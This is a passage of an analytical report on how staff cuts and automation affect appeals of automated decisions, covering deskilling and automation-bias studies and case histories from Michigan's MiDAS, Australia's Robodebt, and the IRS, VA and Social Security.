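An organisation that has cut too many staff can recover general skills by hiring people back. An underwriter doesn't forget how to read a credit file in a year, and another lender may have employed her in the meantime. But when she returns, she won't know, for example, that the meaning of the telephone data changed in March or that the vendor replaced the model in June. Someone who was there has to tell her, or she has to work it out from complaints.

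Rehiring also works only while there are experienced people to rehire. Bainbridge noted the concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An appeals office could likewise do well for years after automation because its reviewers once made the decisions themselves, so a good first year is weak evidence that the cut did no harm.

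### Whether skill fades in the staff who stay

Bainbridge also expected skills to fade in people who remain but only monitor. An experienced operator may have become inexperienced by the time something unusual goes wrong and he has to take over, which requires more skill than average.

The best-known recent evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark suspected growths on the screen in late 2021. From then on, whether a doctor had the AI's help depended on the date of the appointment. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived, and in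 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the result. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before. Osmani's explanation would still be a concern for people who appeal decisions, because staff cuts also increase workload.

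A Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

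| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial is small, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. Still, the Norwegian doctors used the AI for months and then worked without it, so their trial is a better test of lasting skill loss than the Polish comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

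The case that a few months of AI use ruins an expert's skill is therefore weak. People who never learned the task are a greater worry for appeals, and neither study covers them. Colonoscopists keep performing colonoscopies, and a laboratory tells them whether the growth they removed was an adenoma. But an appeals officer who wrongly upholds a refusal usually hears nothing more, because the applicant gives up. If Bainbridge was right about feedback, skill should be harder to build and easier to lose in appeals than in colonoscopy.

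### Reviewers who see the computer's answer first

An appeals reviewer normally knows the computer's answer before she opens the file. To test how this affects experts, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI improved their estimates overall. But at a rate of about 7%, experts abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing the AI's. On average, the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first judgement.

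The experts worked under time pressure for half of each round. They didn't make the harmful switch more often then, but they relied on the AI more and made larger errors. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less. This supports keeping experienced reviewers and giving them time, although estimating a tumour percentage is simpler than judging whether a claimant had good reason to leave a job.

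Effort also affects whether people correct errors. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. In many offices it is quicker to uphold a decision than to reverse it, because a reviewer who reverses it has to write reasons and reopen the case.

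Some of the older evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none.

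Gaudeul and colleagues, for example, had the German and Italian professionals choose between two applicants twelve times. Some worked alone, some with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that following the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals picked the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant much higher. They followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, because people mostly made their own choices and followed the AI when it matched their preferences.

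In later interviews, some of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer employed by a lender may be in the same position, and she would still work for the lender after being trained about automation bias.

Experience doesn't always protect people either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. The pathologists showed the opposite pattern, possibly because they had already made their own estimates and the recruiters had not.

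In an appeal, unlike in all these experiments, somebody has objected to the decision and has usually explained why, which should help the reviewer. But the 7% figure leaves out errors that reviewers would miss even without the AI, because Rosbach and colleagues counted only experts who would have been right on their own. Suppose a lender's experienced reviewers would spot 70 of 100 errors on their own and abandon 5 of those after seeing the computer's answer, which leaves 65 corrections. Their replacements would spot 20 and abandon 1, which leaves 19. Automation bias would fall from 5 cases to 1, but 46 more people would lose appeals they should have won.

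### Whether an AI model can do the reviewer's job

The fourth premise looks weaker every year. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 and other models a case that earlier researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger severely injured in a car accident is suing the driver. Kansas law caps her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, the legal test and how sympathetic each side seemed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time. The judges did so in 52% of cases, and two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, in 50%.

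Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure as a mistake. One of the legal tests was flexible, so some judges may have used discretion the law gave them. In their earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2026), a model, like law students, followed precedent more accurately than judges did. Few people would want law students as judges, and Posner and Saran ask whether good judging sometimes means departing from the letter of the law.

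Many people who challenge automated decisions need the law applied as written. A model that compared Colorado's benefits program with the statute could have found the rule that wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients, and could have searched the staff's thousands of pages of workarounds in minutes.

But in the experiment an earlier judge had already settled the facts, and both sides had filed legal arguments. Ana has no lawyer, and the most important fact in her file is false. Afane and colleagues tested how AI handles incomplete facts by writing unemployment claims based on staff training material from Colorado's labour department. Some of the claims lacked a fact that the law requires. In one, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Her claim depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected to it. If the file doesn't mention an objection, the right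 response is to ask whether she made one.

Four leading AI platforms, given the statutes and official guidance, responded correctly in only 15% of such cases on average. In the rest, they generally decided anyway. When the researchers told them to hold back if information was missing, they also held back on clear cases. The researchers then built a method that lists every legal requirement, checks each one against the facts and allows a decision only if nothing is missing. It was right in 89% of all cases.

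The weakness is therefore fixable, but the fix relies on the department's own guides, which someone who knows the work has to write and update. Out-of-date law is a known problem for AI. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law, parts of which Parliament had amended. ChatGPT answered 6.7% of them wrongly with high confidence, Perplexity 15.0% and Meta AI 31.7%. Meta AI often applied the old rule, while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that leading models scored below 70% on a test of unemployment law across the US states, on a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. These scores will probably date quickly, given the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

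A capable model might solve Ana's case. Given the bureau's file and her address history, it could find the mismatch without anyone telling it to look, and it would do better than an officer who reruns the score. An organisation that gives a good model the whole file, lets it ask the applicant questions and has someone act on what it finds may not need the old reviewers for most cases. The fourth premise is false for that organisation but true for Ana's lender, which cut its analyst and put nothing in her place.

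The organisation still has to know when the AI reviewer is wrong. Bainbridge saw this difficulty in industrial plants, where managers installed a computer because it did better than the operator and then asked the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". Checking is somewhat easier in appeals because the claimant reports the fault, while the operator had to watch for rare ones, but whoever receives the report still has to be able to judge it.

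### The argument that human oversight protects the system

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, went further than Bainbridge and argued that legally requiring human oversight can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. They all assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that almost all the evidence was against this.

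American judges often override a risk score that favours releasing a defendant before trial. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, since they can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green is equally doubtful about human review after the event. The person already harmed has to ask for it and may not know how. He also expects the reviewer to be no better than anyone else at judging the algorithm.

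His second criticism is that oversight makes bad systems acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed program decide alone can adopt it if a person signs off on the results, then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green finds the same evasion in the Loomis case. Wisconsin's court allowed judges to consider the risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green asks why judges should use the score if it can't change a sentence.

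Companies and agencies can use a right to appeal in the same way. An insurer whose program refuses too many claims can answer its critics by pointing to the appeals desk, even if only one trainee works there.

The strongest evidence against Green comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some caseworkers saw an algorithm's prediction while choosing which reports to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills calculated that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. Because the trial depended on the knowledge of professionals doing their own job, it supports using experienced staff but not having a trainee sign refusals.

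Green's doubts about review after the event also rest mostly on experiments in which people second-guess a prediction without learning anything new. Someone who appeals often brings new evidence. If Ana sends a letter from the card company confirming that the account isn't hers, the officer only has to accept that the model's input was false and have the authority to act on it. He doesn't need to outperform the model. Green's argument applies much better to the officer who reruns the model and reports the same 0.17.

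Others accept much of the evidence and blame the working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. Its conditions for oversight include training employees on cases where the system is known to be wrong and assuring them that overriding it won't damage their careers. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers argue that oversight sometimes works and often fails, so regulators should require organisations to test it. In their own experiment, people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

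Green's remedy is close to theirs. He would make an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. That evidence would hold only for the staff the agency tested. If an agency showed that twelve experienced reviewers catch most errors and then kept only two of them, it would have to run the test again.

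## What happened where agencies automated and cut staff

Several public agencies have automated decisions and lost experienced staff at about the same time, and their records give some idea of what those staff contributed. The records are hard to interpret because other things usually changed too, and a new law, a surge of claims or a tighter quota can produce wrong decisions even without layoffs. Blaming the cuts makes sense only if the people who left would have caught the mistakes.

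### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program compared what people receiving unemployment benefits said they had earned with what their employers reported. When the figures differed, it opened a fraud case, and until August 2015 it could decide the case without any employee looking at the file.

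The program's arithmetic created many of the differences. Claimants report earnings by the week and employers by the quarter, so the program spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose Luis earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses his job, and draws benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His employer truthfully reports $6,000. The program divides this by 13 and attributes about $460 in earnings to each week, including the seven for which Luis reported no earnings.

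The program then sent an online questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had meant to give false information. He had ten days to answer. If he missed the deadline, the program recorded fraud, and state law added a penalty of four times the overpayment, plus interest. For seven weeks at the maximum weekly benefit of $362, Luis would owe $2,534 in benefits and $10,136 in penalties.

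Around the time of the launch, the agency laid off roughly 400 people, about a third of its staff, according to press reports. An examiner could have cleared Luis in a few minutes by calling his employer and asking which weeks he had worked.

A claimant had 30 days to protest to the agency, and could then appeal to an administrative law judge, a state appeals commission and the courts. But the agency posted many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and the notices did not explain what the suspicion was based on. Some people first heard of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, long after the 30 days had passed.

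The agency later went back over its fraud findings from those two years.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 false findings, or 70% of the total. An earlier check of 22,427 findings made by the program alone had found an error rate of 93%.

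The best evidence from Michigan that cutting staff did harm is that findings involving an employee were wrong about half as often as those made without one. This isn't proof, because the agency didn't assign cases at random, and the ones that reached an employee may have included more real fraud. Findings involving an employee still had a 44% error rate, which suggests that the remaining employees often accepted the program's results. The layoffs didn't cause the false accusations, since the formula was wrong whoever used it, but they removed the phone calls that would have stopped many of them.

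Individual appeals did not fix the program. The agency ended the automatic findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court, and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. The refunds came too late for people who had already gone bankrupt. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek money damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

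### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a national scale with its Robodebt scheme. Centrelink, the office that pays Australian benefits, reduces a person's payment according to what she earned in each fortnight. When the tax office's total for the year seemed to disagree with Centrelink's records, a compliance officer used to ask the person about it, and could use legal powers to get payslips from her employer. From 2015 the government took the officer out of most cases. It sent the person a letter telling her to explain the difference online, and if she didn't, the program divided her annual income by 26 and treated the average as her income in every fortnight.

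The effect is easiest to see with simplified benefit rules. Suppose the full payment is A$500 a fortnight, and a person loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. Mei earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and claims the full payment.

| | What happened | What the program assumed |
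|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Payment due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Payment due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Mei reported everything correctly and still owes A$5,850, plus a 10% recovery fee that the government at first added. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, and they seldom claim unemployment benefit. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady earnings.

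He also explains why the scheme was unlawful. The law required the government to use actual fortnightly income. Centrelink had to prove the debt, but the scheme made the person disprove it, often with payslips from a job she had left years before. The average did not show what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, so the decision had no evidence to support it.

The government began Robodebt by removing the manual check, not by laying off large numbers of staff. The check had limited how fast cases could be processed. Officers had handled around 20,000 such cases a year, and the program could start that many in a week. According to Carney, the scheme eventually raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. At the old pace, officers would have needed about 40 years to raise that many, even if every officer had used the averaging formula. Officers had sometimes used averages before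 2015, so the old process also had flaws.

People could ask Centrelink for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine the facts and replace the decision. From 2017 some Tribunal members set debts aside because an average could not prove them. Carney was one of these members, so he is well informed but not neutral.

The department accepted the rulings in the individual cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have asked the tribunal's second tier to overturn those rulings, but that tier published its decisions, and losing there would have created a public precedent. The first tier generally kept its decisions private, so neither a person who received the same kind of debt a month later nor her lawyer could find out that a tribunal member had already called it baseless.

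The scheme therefore lasted until somebody got the question before a court. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed to Federal Court orders declaring her debt invalid. That month it stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds. In 2021 the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

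According to Carney, the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in September 2025 cost A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation. With the A$112 million from the earlier class action, the total is about A$2.4 billion, excluding what the government spent running and defending the scheme.

Robodebt does not fit easily with the argument that people cannot contest automated decisions because the expert staff have left. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful, so people who understood the problem were still employed, and tribunal members understood it too. Senior officials had the answer and did not act on it. Keeping the compliance officers would have reduced the number of victims, because they worked slowly and asked employers for payslips, but the same senior officials would have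 been in charge.

### The Internal Revenue Service

In Michigan and Australia, software took over a task and staff became unnecessary, but at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the staff left first. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount stayed mostly unchanged in 2026 despite more than 4,000 hires. This implies that almost as many people left in 2026 as joined.

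*IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026) gives a slightly different count, putting the reduction in IRS staff at nearly a third. The agency also moved IT and human resources employees into entry-level roles for 120 days to answer taxpayers and process returns.

According to the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the agency's headcount is "consistent with historical staffing", but the cuts happened quickly and many experienced employees left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). Headcount counts a new employee the same as one with twenty years of experience in partnership tax, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone can still resolve a difficult dispute.

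Much of what the IRS sends taxpayers was automated long before the cuts. A program compares each return with the forms that employers, banks and brokers file, and it proposes more tax when the return leaves something out. Suppose a broker reports that Grace sold shares for $20,000 but doesn't report that she had paid $19,500 for them. The program may treat the whole $20,000 as profit. At a tax rate of 15%, it proposes $3,000 when she owes $75. She can correct this by sending the purchase record, which a new employee could accept as easily as an experienced one.

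Another taxpayer's dispute might be about whether $20,000 from her uncle's business was a gift or wages, and no document may settle that. She can take it to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, whose officers can settle based on the chance that the IRS would lose in court. If an officer thinks she has a 40% chance of winning a dispute over $10,000 of tax, he can settle for $6,000. To estimate that chance, he has to know how judges have decided similar cases. A newcomer who puts it at 10% would offer to settle for $9,000. The taxpayer can refuse and go to the Tax Court, generally within 90 days of the formal notice, but a lawyer may cost more than the $3,000 difference.

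Losing experienced staff is likely to do the most harm in the IRS's Appeals office, but there is little evidence about that office. *A Matter of Balance* (Haukebo and Lemons, 2026) describes growing concern among tax practitioners and their clients about its staffing and procedures. Practitioners benefit from a generous Appeals office, but they also see more of its work than anyone else outside the agency. In late 2025 the software company Salesforce said that Appeals, the IRS's lawyers and the Taxpayer Advocate Service would use its AI agents to support staff, but not to make final decisions.

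The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an ombudsman inside the IRS for people whose cases have gone wrong, found that taxpayers who needed help had more trouble getting it after the staff cuts (Newhouse, 2026, *Despite taxing year, IRS watchdog reports mostly smooth filing season*). The head of the service said that refunds in the 2026 season had gone better than expected, but telephone service had not (ABC News, 2026, *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*).

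These findings are consistent because most returns are correct, and a computer can process them with few people. People with correct returns never need the staff who left, so a smooth filing season is good for most taxpayers but shows little about how disputes are handled. To find that out, the IRS would need to compare how Appeals settled similar cases in 2024 and 2026.

So far, agencies have corrected the cuts mainly by hiring. This should improve phone service fairly soon, but new appeals officers will need years of casework and experienced colleagues to learn from.

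### Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation for injuries and illnesses from military service, and monthly benefits to some survivors. When an employee decides a disability claim, a tool called Automated Decision Support gathers the evidence and separate software helps set the rating. For some survivors' claims, a program does everything, from reading the death certificate to approving payment and writing the letter.

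Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) covers a House hearing in April at which VA officials defended the evidence tool. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, said the tool doesn't make decisions and "will not deny a claim". For a Navy veteran, it might check the dates of service and whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain coasts, then show the employee which requirements the veteran has met. Her colleague Sandra Flint said the employee can then look for anything missing.

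*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, describes an earlier version of the tool that summarized blood-pressure evidence. Each summary carried a note that the tool hadn't checked every source and that the employee remained responsible for the rest. In the inspector general's sample of 60 claims, inaccurate summaries led to wrong decisions in more than a quarter. The tool didn't deny any claims itself, but employees relied on its summaries when they made those decisions.

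#### Fewer staff, more decisions

VA's benefits administration added 7,300 claims processors, an increase of more than 50%, to prepare for the PACT Act of 2022, which made millions of veterans eligible for benefits for toxic exposures. It has since lost 5,000 employees, or 15% of its workforce, including 2,400 processors, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026). By these figures, it still has about 4,900 more processors than before the law, though many have only a few years' experience. It has recently begun hiring again.

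A veteran who disagrees with a decision can send new evidence in a supplemental claim, ask a senior employee for a higher-level review of the existing file, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The veteran can then appeal the Board's decision to a federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

The average processing time for veterans' claims fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in April 2026. The backlog of claims older than 125 days has fallen from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000. Much of this improvement began before the cuts, as the new hires finished training.

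VA also denies a larger share of claims. Internal figures obtained by NOTUS show that the denial rate rose from 35% in fiscal year 2024 to 39% in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. In that quarter VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same quarter two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. Hurried staff may be denying good claims, or the strongest claims under the PACT Act may have come in early and left weaker ones behind. The number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since January 2025, but this could be because more people are objecting or because fewer employees are handling the reviews.

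Paul Rushing had a stroke at 54, which he blames on chemicals at the Army base where he served. VA denied his claim, citing a doctor's opinion on a question that he says the doctor never considered. The letter also discussed medical problems he didn't have. In July he sent new evidence from a VA physician, and within days VA denied the claim again without assessing that evidence, which it was supposed to consider. Rushing suspects that someone copied text from another veteran's letter. It isn't clear from his case whether software was involved.

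#### The dispute over accuracy

VA employees said that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can lead to benefits being delayed or denied, according to a November investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). Such accounts are good evidence of how mistakes happen, but employees see only their own files and can't tell whether errors are rising across the department.

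A VA spokesperson told NOTUS in August that internal measures showed accuracy increasing. Devlin had told the House hearing that accuracy was above 94%, and a congressman replied that VA also reported 83.31%. Both figures can be right, because the higher one is the share of individual issues decided correctly and the lower one is the share of claims with every issue decided correctly. If a claim has three issues and VA decides each correctly 94% of the time, the chance of getting all three right is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 83%. A veteran with one wrong issue may be underpaid for years, so the lower figure is closer to what matters to him.

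Even that figure has risen, from about 79% in 2024 to about 83%, while the number of processors fell. If the cuts had made decisions much worse, the figure should have fallen, unless the measure misses many errors. The inspector general's office thinks it does. Lisa Van Haeren, the office's director of evaluations and audits, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited list to check for errors and that her auditors find a higher error rate. She also said the benefits administration is so focused on production that quality suffers.

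Her office's own reviews found a great deal wrong, but much of it dates from before the cuts.

| What the inspector general examined | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which VA proposed or made cuts to a veteran's compensation | About 9,300 of 27,100 had at least one error (34%) | 2024 |
| Automated decisions granting death benefits | At least 8,000 of about 8,100 had a legal or procedural flaw | September 2023 to August 2024 |
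| One senior employee's approvals of disability decisions | Thousands inaccurately authorised | Complaint received July 2024 |

The figures on reductions come from VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026). Staffing was near its peak at the time, so understaffing can't be the main explanation.

VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes a complaint that a manager let a senior employee in Philadelphia approve hundreds of decisions a day "blindly". At 200 a day, the employee would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. VA did not scrutinize these decisions enough even when it had enough staff.

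Employees also sometimes have to correct the rating program, which they can override when they disagree with it. The AI Act requires this kind of human control in Europe. VA OIG (2026) describes these overrides as critical to accurate ratings and makes five recommendations for improving the process and its guidance. If an employee doesn't record why she overrode the program, the veteran and the next reviewer can't tell whether she was right. VA is testing a dashboard to help offices monitor overrides and aims to finish it by the end of December 2026.

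VA would have made many mistakes in 2025 even if nobody had left, because some of the causes were older. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress, the GAO's chief scientist described weak management of processors' training and poor oversight of the contractors who examine veterans (Thomas, 2026). The PACT Act also made it harder to work out the date from which VA owes a payment, because a processor has to combine where and when someone served with which illnesses the law presumes are connected to that service.

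The pressure on the remaining staff is newer. Employees must spend 80% of their working hours on cases, and those who miss their targets risk dismissal. They told NOTUS that training sessions and computer failures no longer excuse a missed target. Overtime is compulsory again. VA ended its union agreements in 2025 and soon afterwards raised the quota for the Board's attorneys. In a survey commissioned by their union, around 97% said the new quota made errors more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The union is fighting the quota, so these figures should be read with some caution.

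Attorneys say that when they find one mistake, they now send the case back to the regional office without looking for others. A veteran whose file contains two errors may wait for the first to be corrected, receive another denial because of the second, and have to appeal again. VA could measure this by counting how often returned cases come back on appeal with a mistake that was already in the file. Each return also restarts the count of how long the claim has been pending, so the old claim disappears from the backlog.

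Quotas and staff cuts are hard to separate, because managers with fewer people usually ask more of each one. But the quota is still a choice, since VA could have lost 2,400 processors and let the queue grow. Veterans would then have waited longer for more careful decisions.

#### Software that can only approve

VA's death-benefit program, which has been deciding claims since 2020, is the most fully automated of its systems. The program grants the benefit if a claim meets all its rules. Otherwise an employee takes over, much as a clinician does in Medicare's WISeR pilot. A survivor therefore shouldn't lose money because the program is too strict, which makes it the safest of VA's systems in that respect. Investigators found no wrongful denials, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

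The VA's inspector general found flaws in nearly every decision it reviewed (*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims*, 2026). The evidence supported most of the grants, but VA made improper payments in at least 2% of them. Those payments totaled at least $2.7 million over a year, or very roughly $17,000 for each bad decision. In some of these cases, no medical evidence connected the death to military service.

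The most common flaws were in the letters, which left out evidence that VA had considered or findings in the survivor's favour. By law, favourable findings bind later decision-makers unless VA made a clear and unmistakable error, so an omission can hurt a widow who has already been paid. If VA questions her benefit three years later and the letter doesn't record its finding that her husband's heart disease came from his service, she may have to prove the connection again, and his doctor may have retired by then.

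VA's quality checks were also weaker for these decisions than for those its staff made. The checklist for the program mainly covered whether it had read the data correctly and followed its rules. It didn't cover whether the decision met the law, so it wouldn't catch a faulty rule.

After seeing the preliminary findings in March 2025, VA removed from its manual the requirement for a long explanation in survivors' decisions. The change applied to employees' decisions as well as the program's, so the software's shortcoming became the standard for both. VA has since revised the checklist, and the inspector general closed that recommendation in July 2026. The recommendation to make the automated decisions and letters comply fully with the law is still listed as open on VA OIG's website.

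In the PACT Act, Congress told VA to plan its new systems on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to decide claims. In the plan it sent to Congress, VA did not fully explain that its death-benefit program already decided claims without them.

Losing staff could make these flaws harder to fix, because the Pension and Fiduciary Service employees who wrote the program's rules would have to find the faulty ones. It can't explain any of the flaws, because the program was designed to work without staff.

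### Social Security

The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, has lost 14% of its workforce since January 2025, and about half of the 8,000 lost jobs involved dealing directly with the public (Bramwell, 2026, *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*). Yet the agency reports shorter waits on its national telephone line and says its queue of new disability claims has fallen below a million, from a record of about 1.2 million in 2024. These improvements look at first like evidence against this report's argument.

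The telephone figures partly reflect automation, because software now answers many of the calls and fewer people wait for an employee. Critics object that the published average excludes time spent waiting for a callback. A quick automated answer helps a caller who wants to know when her payment arrives, but someone whose earnings record contains another person's wages needs an employee who can correct it, and 4,000 fewer people now work in jobs like that.

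The disability figures have a simpler explanation. Social Security pays for the first decision on a disability claim, but state agencies employ most of the examiners and doctors who make it, so the federal cuts fell mostly on other staff. The queue can also shrink when fewer people apply.

Software has long helped the examiners. One program picks out new claims that are very likely to succeed so that examiners can approve them quickly, and others search medical records for relevant evidence. On appeal, a tool called Insight checks draft decisions by the agency's judges for inconsistencies and other common mistakes. Insight doesn't decide anything itself. Its designers included lawyers who had spent years reviewing judges' decisions, and they put some of what they knew into the software before they left.

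A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, usually by a different examiner in the same state agency. After that she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then apply to Social Security's Appeals Council, and finally go to a federal court. The hearing is usually the first time she meets the person who decides her case. She can explain what she can and can't do in a working day, which her medical records may not mention.

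People who appeal have to complete the forms on time and collect the right records before the hearing, and they have often relied on their local office for help. Without that help, some will miss the deadline or give up. The agency's figures would then improve because it would receive fewer appeals and have a shorter queue.

None of the agency's favorable figures measures whether its decisions are correct. An office can clear a queue by working better or by refusing claims faster, and the two look the same in the statistics until someone overturns the refusals. At Social Security, a claimant wrongly refused in December 2026 may spend most of 2027 waiting for reconsideration and then for a hearing, so a judge may not discover the mistake until 2028.

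## Challenging a lender, a bank or a credit bureau

A lender may turn down an applicant who would certainly repay, as long as it doesn't discriminate on a forbidden ground and sends the notices the law requires. Even if Ana proved that her true risk of default is 0.04, the lender would not owe her the $12,000. By contrast, a Social Security claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to her benefit, and a judge who finds that she meets them can order the agency to pay.

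People who challenge financial companies often have to contest something other than the refusal itself. An applicant can ask the lender to reconsider as a favour, or use her legal rights over the data about her. A bank customer can object to the way the bank treated him. Insurance is closer to Social Security, because a policyholder has already paid and can sue if the insurer refuses a claim that the contract covers.

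### Asking a lender to reconsider

Many lenders will review a refused application if the applicant phones or writes, a process called reconsideration. An underwriter sees the application, the credit bureau's report, any payslips, the score and the main reasons for it. The underwriter can correct a mistyped income and rerun the model, or ask for another document. He may also be able to override the score and approve the loan.

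Lenders have good reasons to limit overrides. A score is of little use if underwriters ignore it whenever an applicant is persuasive or reminds them of themselves, and a lender that abolishes overrides may become fairer. But an override is the only way to act on a fact the model has no field for, such as Ana's address history.

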